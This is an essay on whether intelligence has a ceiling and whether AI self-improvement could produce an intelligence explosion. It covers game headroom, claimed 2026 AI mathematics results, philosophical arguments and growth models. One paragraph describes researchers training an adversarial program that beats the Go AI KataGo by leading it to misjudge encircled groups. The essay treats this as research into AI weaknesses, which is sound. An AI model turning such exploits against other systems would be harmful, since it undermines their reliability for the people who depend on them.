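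Amodei expects the returns in biology to be high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. More talented researchers could in his view make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, for several reasons:

- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck.
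- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.
- Successful projects often had small budgets.
- Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers can pursue them at the same time.

The CRISPR example is the most persuasive because the missing ingredient was an idea. Repeated success is weaker evidence of skill, since success also attracts funding and good colleagues. A tenfold increase in discoveries would not make patients respond to treatments faster, so the benefits could arrive much later than the ideas. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. An obstacle like this that holds up a project due this year might not hold up one that has decades.

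### Getting more from the same data

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people use very little of the information in their data. In a world full of Einsteins, stars begin to flicker in a coded pattern, one bit per second. The message contains about four million bits, less data than many digital photographs, and the next one arrives ten years later. By comparing these messages, people work out the physics of the senders' universe. They eventually discover that they are living in a simulation and outwit the aliens running it. The aliens think so slowly that half a billion years of human work takes only three of their days.

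Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can deduce from it, but denies that this limit must be anywhere near human performance. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist's reply, argues that the first few webcam frames rule out a vast number of possible worlds, but frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The footage also doesn't show that masses attract. Two apples attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video they fall side by side without moving together, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract.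 To measure this attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with heavy lead balls and shield it from air currents. The physicist also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by programs that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

A commenter answered that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind with better mathematics, which would make it a serious candidate from the start. Under Solomonoff induction, that depends on how many more bits general relativity takes to state. A theory that takes ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight, and one that takes 100 more starts with practically none. If the two theories fit the frames equally well, their relative weights don't change. So Yudkowsky may be right that a superintelligence would think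 of general relativity, but it would need better data to find out whether the theory is true.

The physicist agrees that an AI with the same experimental results could discover the laws of physics much faster than people did, and that a real AI would not be limited to a few frames of video. It could point a telescope at Mercury, whose orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions. Choosing the most informative observations would let it learn more from the same amount of data.

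Simulation can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one drug candidate in 1,000 works, and a simulation approves it along with 10% of the others. About 100 candidates are left, so a laboratory that tests them one at a time needs about 50 tests on average, instead of 500, to find the one that works. The simulation only works out the consequences of chemistry that people already know, and it would mislead the laboratory if that chemistry were wrong.

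### Limits on results

Randomness and chaos limit what intelligence can achieve, not intelligence itself. If AI systems stopped improving at weather forecasting once they could predict three weeks ahead, the cause could be the atmosphere, and the same systems might keep getting better at designing drugs. To show that intelligence itself has a limit, a skeptic would need evidence that performance levels off even on tasks where better answers are still possible and the necessary data is available.

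People can often reach a goal without making the prediction it seems to require. Doctors could never have predicted which people smallpox would infect over the following decades, but vaccination eradicated the disease. Some tasks do resemble forecasting the weather. A skeptic who cares only about results could argue that if most valuable tasks were like this, superintelligence would be possible but would change little.

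## How far are humans from the limit?

If people already did most things about as well as the available data allows, a superintelligence would add little. The room for improvement varies by task, and for most tasks nobody can measure it because nobody knows what the best possible performance would be. Board games are an exception, since their rules determine perfect play.

### Headroom in games

An attentive child can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, which leaves no room to improve. In checkers, Marion Tinsley came close to perfect play, losing only seven games in a 45-year career, two of them to a program called Chinook. In 2007 Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and his colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Even a perfect player could therefore have beaten Tinsley only when he made a mistake, which he rarely did.

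Chess has much more room above the best humans. The highest rating anyone has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, puts the best chess engines above 3,500. With a gap of about 620 rating points, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score fewer than three points in a hundred games against such an engine, counting a draw as half a point. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

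The best chess engines are probably close to perfect. When two of the strongest play from the normal starting position, they nearly always draw, so tournament organizers have to start them from lopsided positions to get decisive games. We would expect this if chess is a draw with perfect play and the engines rarely make a losing mistake. This isn't proof, since two similar engines might draw because they overlook the same things. Computers have worked out perfect play only for positions with seven pieces or fewer.

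Go programs are also far ahead of people, but they are not close to perfect play. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 100–0. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero 1,446 Elo points higher, which corresponds to odds of about 4,000 to 1 in its favor in a single game.

Yet strong Go programs have weaknesses that no perfect player would have. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Ordinary amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by leading KataGo to misjudge large encircled groups of stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

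### What constrains a brain

Some parts of the human nervous system are near a limit. A rod cell in the eye, for example, can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine eyes, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and did little to help our ancestors until they had a culture to use it in.

The human brain also evolved under severe constraints. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. That is only about 20 watts, which limits how much the brain can compute, however efficient it is. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in a chip can switch billions of times.

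In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization. If our ancestors' intelligence rose slowly, civilization would have begun soon after they became intelligent enough to start one, and humans have had little time to evolve much further since then.

The dates fit this only loosely. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. That delay is long, but short compared with the roughly three million years in which our ancestors' brains tripled in size. It could also mean that the minimum had more to do with climate or population than with intelligence. Human brains stopped growing well before farming began, so they may have reached a biological limit, though not one that applies to machines.

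### What digital systems can add

The table sets Genewein and colleagues' list of six digital advantages beside rough figures for people.

| Advantage | Digital system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Takes in several books in seconds | Needs almost seven hours to read a 100,000-word book |
| Internal speed | Runs faster, or follows more lines of thought at once, on better hardware | Cannot speed up neurons |
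| Working memory | Can hold far more than a person, with no known ceiling nearby | Holds about four items in mind at once |
| Changing hardware | Can move to a better computer, perhaps while running | Keeps the same brain for life |
| Copying | Can copy everything, including what it has learned | Needs decades to train another expert |
| Sharing experience | Can pass on raw records and even the adjustments that learning produced | Conveys about 40 bits a second in speech |

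These advantages bear on a ceiling in different ways. As Genewein and colleagues point out, copying a system a million times doesn't make any copy more intelligent, though the copies may achieve more together. Speed saves time, but a larger working memory seems more likely to change what an individual can think of, because a person who can compare only a few ideas at once may never notice a connection that involves fifty.

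More computing power also requires a good method for using it. Brute-force search fails in nearly every interesting domain, including chess, where most of the gains have come from better ways of choosing what to search.

Digital systems have drawbacks too. Analog computation might use less energy, and a digital machine has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people benefit from their slow input and output. Because people can communicate so little, they have to form compact models of the world and of each other, which a machine that can absorb everything might never need to do. AI models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human abstractions, but it is unclear whether this will be enough when they need new abstractions.

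### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a better test of human limits than games are, because many of the most capable people in history have worked on it for a living. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that none of them had been able to solve.

The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from an easily described set, lie on one particular line. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. In August a member of staff at Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis, and Claude failed. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude's attempt raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

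Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released his successful proof with Claude on November 20, 102 days after that announcement. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

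The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude's work for months. Marcus doubts that current AI could have produced the proof without Alpöge. The proof therefore shows that an expert working with AI can go well beyond what experts had done without it.

OpenAI's results depended less on human guidance. In September its internal model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that the work took 88 hours.

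On October 6 OpenAI released a much larger set of results from an internal model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error.

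If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them, and these were problems that mathematicians had left open. Finding solutions can also be cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all the solutions for an earlier set of ten results at roughly $2,000.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to the objection that AI companies publicize whichever famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of very capable AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky making this point. He adds that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

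These results show that the best mathematicians had not come close to exhausting their own subject, but not that machines have ideas people could never have. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. People developed that theory, and with another century they might have put the argument together themselves.

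### Where people are still ahead

The same models do worse at ordinary research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

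Models are also poor judges of research proposals. For a test called TASTE (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models to pick the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

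When people outperform machines at a task, they show that a higher level of performance is possible than the machines have reached. That doesn't show that machines are approaching their ceiling, as a skeptic might conclude, or that nothing could do better than people.

The TASTE results suggest that progress in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to research judgment, but they can't show much more than that. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the test can barely distinguish the best model from random guessing. People also agree with the experts only about three-quarters of the time, which makes it hard to tell how high a perfect judge would score.

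Claude's failure in August is a useful warning against treating a weakness as evidence of a ceiling, since a later attempt succeeded within four months. The example is imperfect, though, because that attempt had months of expert guidance, and we can't tell how much of the difference came from that guidance.

Mukunda attributes the uneven results to differences between fields. AI has done best in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where training data is plentiful, feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong. He expects intelligence to be worth less on the problems that remain. Samuel Langley, for example, had an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers' and $50,000 of government money, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac because he had relied on small models that didn't scale up. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. If Mukunda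 is right, it may be hard to surpass human performance in fields where feedback is slower, but his argument doesn't show that humans have reached the limit there.

### Is there an asymptote just above us?

Howey suspects that a ceiling is within sight. He thinks it as likely as not that only a finite number of things can be known. His evidence is chess, where engines quickly surpassed people and then improved more slowly as they approached an asymptote, a level that a curve gets ever closer to without crossing. The neurosurgeon Jeff Arle took up the same theme in a 2025 paper, *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis*.

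Chess is a poor guide here because draws limit ratings. If a perfect player won five of every 100 games against today's best engine and drew the rest, its rating would be only 17 points higher, no matter how much better it understood the game.

Even if Howey is right about the asymptote, people would still be below it. He expects computers to reach a limit "at some multiple beyond us", which could leave room for superintelligence.

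Hutter can't rule out that people are already near the limit of intelligence. He observes that behavior once considered irrational often turns out to be sensible when we identify the goal behind it. Perhaps people already achieve their goals almost as well as anything could, given what they can see and do. In that case, much faster machines would be more intelligent than people, but an observer could still understand what they were doing by recording them and playing the recording back in slow motion.

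Hutter knows of no good argument that people are near the limit of what biology allows, let alone what software allows. Speed alone does not explain why dogs are more intelligent than worms, or people more intelligent than dogs, so he finds it plausible that something could surpass people in a similar way. The mathematical results of 2026 are also evidence that people are not near-optimal, at least for one goal. Thousands of mathematicians wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they failed for 167 years even though a proof existed.

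Hutter's suggestion is harder to refute for goals such as keeping friends or living contentedly, because nobody has a scale for measuring success at them. A person who seems to be doing badly may also want something other than what the observer assumes.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason to think that nothing could stand as far above people as people stand above apes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could explain. His argument goes roughly like this:

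1. Some systems gain unlimited reach in a single jump. Tally marks are hopeless for large numbers, but ten digits and the idea of place value are enough to write any whole number. A better notation might be shorter, but it could not write more whole numbers.
2. Computers made a similar jump. With enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can.
3. People made the jump in explanation. They can invent new ideas, criticize them and extend their language whenever it falls short. If parts of the world made sense only to some higher being, they would be no different from magic as far as we were concerned, and Deutsch sees no reason to believe in magic.
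4. A machine could therefore surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both by using computers.

The third step is the weak one. Turing gave an exact definition of computation and proved that one machine can do all of it. Nobody has an equally exact definition of explanation, so there is no comparable theorem about people. Running a program by hand is also much easier than inventing it. For example, a patient clerk could carry out every calculation in a physics paper without being able to write the paper.

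Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, that leaves open how fast and how well they can do it. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would get through a 40-year career in about two weeks. Carlsen loses to a chess engine even though he can understand its winning move when someone explains it to him after the game.

Torres reports that written versions of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were more than 250,000 pages long. A mathematician reading 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish one. Humans may be able to understand each step, and mathematicians may find a much shorter version, but the current proof is too long for almost anyone to absorb.

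Deutsch holds that everyone has the same universal capacity, and he attributes the huge differences between people to their ideas and interests. If so, two people can share that capacity even though one discovers general relativity and the other never gets past algebra. A machine could then surpass Einstein by as much as Einstein surpassed the second person without contradicting Deutsch's view.

When a machine does most of the thinking, its user's success no longer measures human intelligence. This complicates the suggestion that people can borrow speed and memory from computers. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could always match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. To avoid this, they compare machines with experts who have only the technology of 2010.

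### Truths closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds almost the opposite view to Deutsch's. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he argues that every kind of mind has concepts it cannot form. A monkey will never grasp what an electron is, however long it lives. McGinn calls this cognitive closure, and he sees no reason to exempt people.

His main example is consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people can look for this property only through introspection or the senses. People can observe their experiences through introspection, but they learn nothing about the brain that way. They can perceive the brain with their senses, but only as an object in space, and no amount of studying such an object leads to the concept of an experience. If neither method can identify the property that connects the brain to experience,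 people will never find it, though a mind that forms concepts in other ways might.

If McGinn is right, some things would remain beyond human understanding however fast people thought. Machines might not understand them either. A machine that learned all its concepts from human writing might have the same gaps, and one with a different design would presumably have gaps of its own.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the monkey is a bad comparison. A monkey cannot understand the question of what an electron is, let alone the answer, whereas people can state the questions McGinn thinks they cannot answer. Language lets people break a hard idea into parts and teach it over years. McGinn could reply that people can state only the problems near the edge of what they can grasp and would never notice the rest.

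Machine proofs may eventually provide some evidence. In October 2026, an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have since worked out how the proof works. Deutsch would predict this. McGinn's view would gain support if machines kept producing short, correct theories that no one could understand even after years of study. The length of the full Riemann proof is a different kind of obstacle, because the proof could be too long for a person to read even if people could understand every idea in it.

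## Would a ceiling prevent an intelligence explosion?

Even if machines could become much more intelligent than the best humans, that might take months or centuries, or never happen. A ceiling only limits how far they can progress. How quickly they progress depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next.

### Growth below a ceiling

Many models of recursive self-improvement start from this equation:

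dA/dt = kA^r

- A is the capability of the best AI system on some scale.
- dA/dt is the rate at which capability is increasing.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- r is the strength of the feedback. Each doubling of A multiplies the rate of increase by 2^r.

If r is less than 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is called singular growth, and it would reach infinity in a finite time if the equation always held. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

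| r | Second doubling takes | Time to 1,000 times the start | Time to a million times the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 74 years | 2,400 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.998 years | 1.999998 years |

With r = 2, capability would become infinite after exactly two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something would stop the growth first, and one candidate is a ceiling. A simple way to add a ceiling at level K is to multiply the growth rate by a brake:

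dA/dt = kA^r × (1 − A/K)

While A is far below K, the bracket is almost 1 and the ceiling has hardly any effect. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards 0 and growth slows, which makes the curve S-shaped. A ceiling 1,000 times the starting level leaves room for about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024, and one a million times the starting level leaves room for about twenty. The next table shows what happens if r is 1 and capability would double every year without a ceiling.

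| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 999 | 512,000 |

After five years the three curves are still almost identical. The height of the ceiling determines how far growth can go, but it has almost no effect on how fast growth starts unless the ceiling is close to the starting level. If K were only twice the starting level, growth would begin at half speed and never complete one doubling. So a ceiling would prevent an intelligence explosion only if AI systems were already near it when they began to improve themselves.

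Growth can still level off much sooner than its early speed suggests. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model treated population growth as singular and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual population is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100, only about one and a half doublings from the 1975 level.

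Ord answers that a model can be useful even if it eventually fails. A curve that fits only briefly may still cover a very wide range of capability. With r = 2, for example, the equation would only have to hold for two years to cover a thousandfold increase.

### When would growth be singular?

Ord traces many estimates of r to a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. It includes two effects that slow research down:

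- Researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling their number multiplies their output by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1.
- Ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage improvement that the same researchers can make in a year falls by a factor of 2^β.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Then r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find. For example, if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3. Ord points out that because A measures efficiency here, this is a model of an explosion in labor, not in intelligence.

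He then asks what happens if the growth rate is some other function of capability, f(A). Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) stays above zero however large A gets. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition. The function A² meets it, but A × log A doesn't. With A × log A, A grows faster than any exponential, and its number of digits grows exponentially, but A never becomes infinite. Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, thought this kind of growth more plausible because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

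Real AI systems improve in steps because each successor takes time to design, train and test. This time is called the generation time. Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it, giving 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on. If the generation time is six months, A passes three million in two and a half years, but it is still finite after any number of years. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with time measured in generations, A would reach infinity by the end of the first generation.

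Ord proves that growth in steps is singular if and only if both of these are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total, so that A eventually passes every level.

If successive generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, although about 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years. Larger improvements cannot compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. But if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, adding just 1 to A in each is enough for A to grow without limit in that time.

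A ceiling rules out singular growth by limiting the total improvement. Ord thinks there is very probably also a minimum generation time, which would rule out such growth by limiting the number of rounds in a given period. Redesigning the software tools around a model might take seconds, but a better training method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else advances.

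Combining the two limits, Ord describes an explosion that goes through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of the research, so the generation time falls. Growth is now faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

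In this sequence the ceiling matters only at the end. The intelligence explosion has already happened by then, without any singular growth.

### Faster or more intelligent?

Hutter finds Ray Solomonoff's 1985 argument for a singularity the most compelling. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

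The AI chip in the section on physics could double its operations per watt about 26 times before the Landauer limit stopped the process. On Solomonoff's schedule, the 26th doubling would finish about two seconds before the end of the fourth year, so the limit would hardly shorten the process. But nobody could design and manufacture a new generation of chips in two seconds, so a minimum generation time would slow the process long before it reached the limit. If each generation took at least a month, 26 doublings would take about five and a half years.

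Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion, and argues that it need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world and asks what they could do with more computing power:

- If it speeds up the programs and their world equally, they notice nothing, except that the universe outside seems to slow down.
- If it adds more programs, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, but Hutter sees no clear link between the size of a group and the quality of its decisions.
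- If it speeds up only the programs, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions. There may be a limit to how much they can get out of the same information.
- If it speeds up only their world, they have more information for each decision but less time to think about it.

People watching from outside would see the programs speed up until they were too fast to follow, and then couldn't tell whether the programs were also becoming more intelligent.

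Hutter thought in 2012 that an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of hardware was implausible, even with better algorithms. Much of the recent debate is about that possibility, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2012, but most of the figures for that improvement measure efficiency. Hutter would count a faster program as more intelligent only if it used the extra speed to find better answers.

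It is uncertain how much AI capability improves with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which combines spending, better chips and better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. If capability is proportional to effective computing power, it also grows tenfold a year. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective computing power as the last, capability rises one step a year. They think either could be true, or anything in between.

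### Why bottlenecks are different

Under a bottleneck, capability keeps growing instead of leveling off as it would under a ceiling. Ord observes that the curve approaches a straight line if something caps the amount by which capability can increase each year, and an exponential if something caps the percentage increase.

A ceiling on one component can limit the whole system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) gives the example of the low-level programs that run on AI chips. If these programs now use 50% of a chip's capacity, no amount of research can make them more than twice as efficient. Similarly, if a system divides its computing power equally between two processes and AI improves only one, the whole system can become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved process eventually needs no computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect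 AI to cause growth spurts of this kind, which end unless AI also starts to improve the other components.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that it can then sustain fast growth long enough to go far beyond that level, but his arguments don't require a ceiling on intelligence.

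One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept increasing its research effort while research productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI systems doing the research would face it too.

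The figures for Moore's law are less discouraging when measured per doubling. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. In Jones's model this makes β about 0.2. If the number of AI researchers doubled whenever hardware capacity did, they could easily overcome that extra difficulty unless they badly duplicated each other's work. But better chips also require new factories, and an industry can't build those twice as fast just because it has twice as many researchers.

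Another of Thorstad's reasons is bottlenecks. An earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022), gives the example of an algorithm in which only nine-tenths of the work can be sped up. However fast that part becomes, the whole algorithm speeds up at most tenfold. He thinks that improving AI will involve many steps that are hard to speed up, such as mining materials, generating power and building factories.

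If AI research as a whole sped up tenfold and then hit such a limit, it would still produce a decade of progress every year. Ord considers that dangerous even if the curve of progress otherwise keeps its ordinary shape. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics, similarly separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. The bottlenecks Thorstad describes are a strong reason to doubt that growth will keep accelerating, but a much weaker reason to doubt a sudden jump in the pace of research.

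He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, exponential growth in computing power led to only linear gains in performance.

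For chess and Go, whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale, since linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. Growth that reached infinity in a finite time would do so on either scale. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks for a scale on which intelligence has grown exponentially and that growth also makes AI proportionately better at designing AI. Without such a scale, we can infer little from hardware trends about how much smarter AI would speed up AI design.

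Thorstad uses these points against two well-known arguments for an intelligence explosion. In one, Chalmers answers the worry about diminishing returns by comparing Turing with the average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also concerns skill at design, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

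The other is Bostrom's model, which calculates how fast AI improves by dividing the effort put into improving it by how hard it is to improve. To get singular growth, Bostrom assumes that a system becomes easier to improve as its intelligence rises. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He supports the assumption by supposing that constant effort had been doubling AI capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant.

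Both objections succeed against the arguments they target. But evidence from a limited period is a problem for skeptics too. Ord points out that whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, so growth that is slow over one period could speed up later. He treats measured returns as some evidence either way and advises researchers to track how those returns change.

### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

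AI researchers spend much of their budget on experiments, which need chips. If a company had a million excellent AI researchers but no additional chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. In 2025 this bottleneck became the main objection to a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought summarized the dispute in a post, and Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle it with data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

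The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can replace computing power. Suppose researchers and computing power both start at 1 and matter equally. The table shows how much research gets done as the number of researchers grows and computing power stays the same.

| Researchers | Research done if σ = 0.5 | Research done if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
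| 1 million | 2 | 250,000 |

When σ is below 1, even infinitely many researchers cannot get past a fixed amount of research per year. Whitfill and Wu show what this means for singular growth on fixed hardware, once AI can fully replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, growth is singular when λ is greater than β, as in Ord's version of the model.
- If σ is exactly 1, growth is singular when λ multiplied by labor's weight in research is greater than β.
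- If σ is below 1, growth is singular only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that researchers and chips can easily replace each other. But AI models also grew enormously, so an experiment near the size of the leading models became more expensive. Counting experiments of that size instead of raw computing power gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without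 extra experiments.

The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully or extrapolate from smaller ones. Skeptics reply that researchers' ideas eventually need a test at full scale.

The data are too limited to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess several of the inputs. They assumed that every company's computing power for research was always a third of its computing power for training, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the estimates, but one that changed over time could invalidate both. When Whitfill and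 Wu priced computing power differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress but does not impose a ceiling, even if σ is close to zero. Algorithms keep improving indefinitely on the same hardware, with each doubling taking longer than the last. Adding chips speeds up progress again.

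### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues don't need to know σ because they estimate how much a more capable model speeds up research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They roughly calculate that progress would accelerate, even with no growth in staff or chips, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the productivity gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

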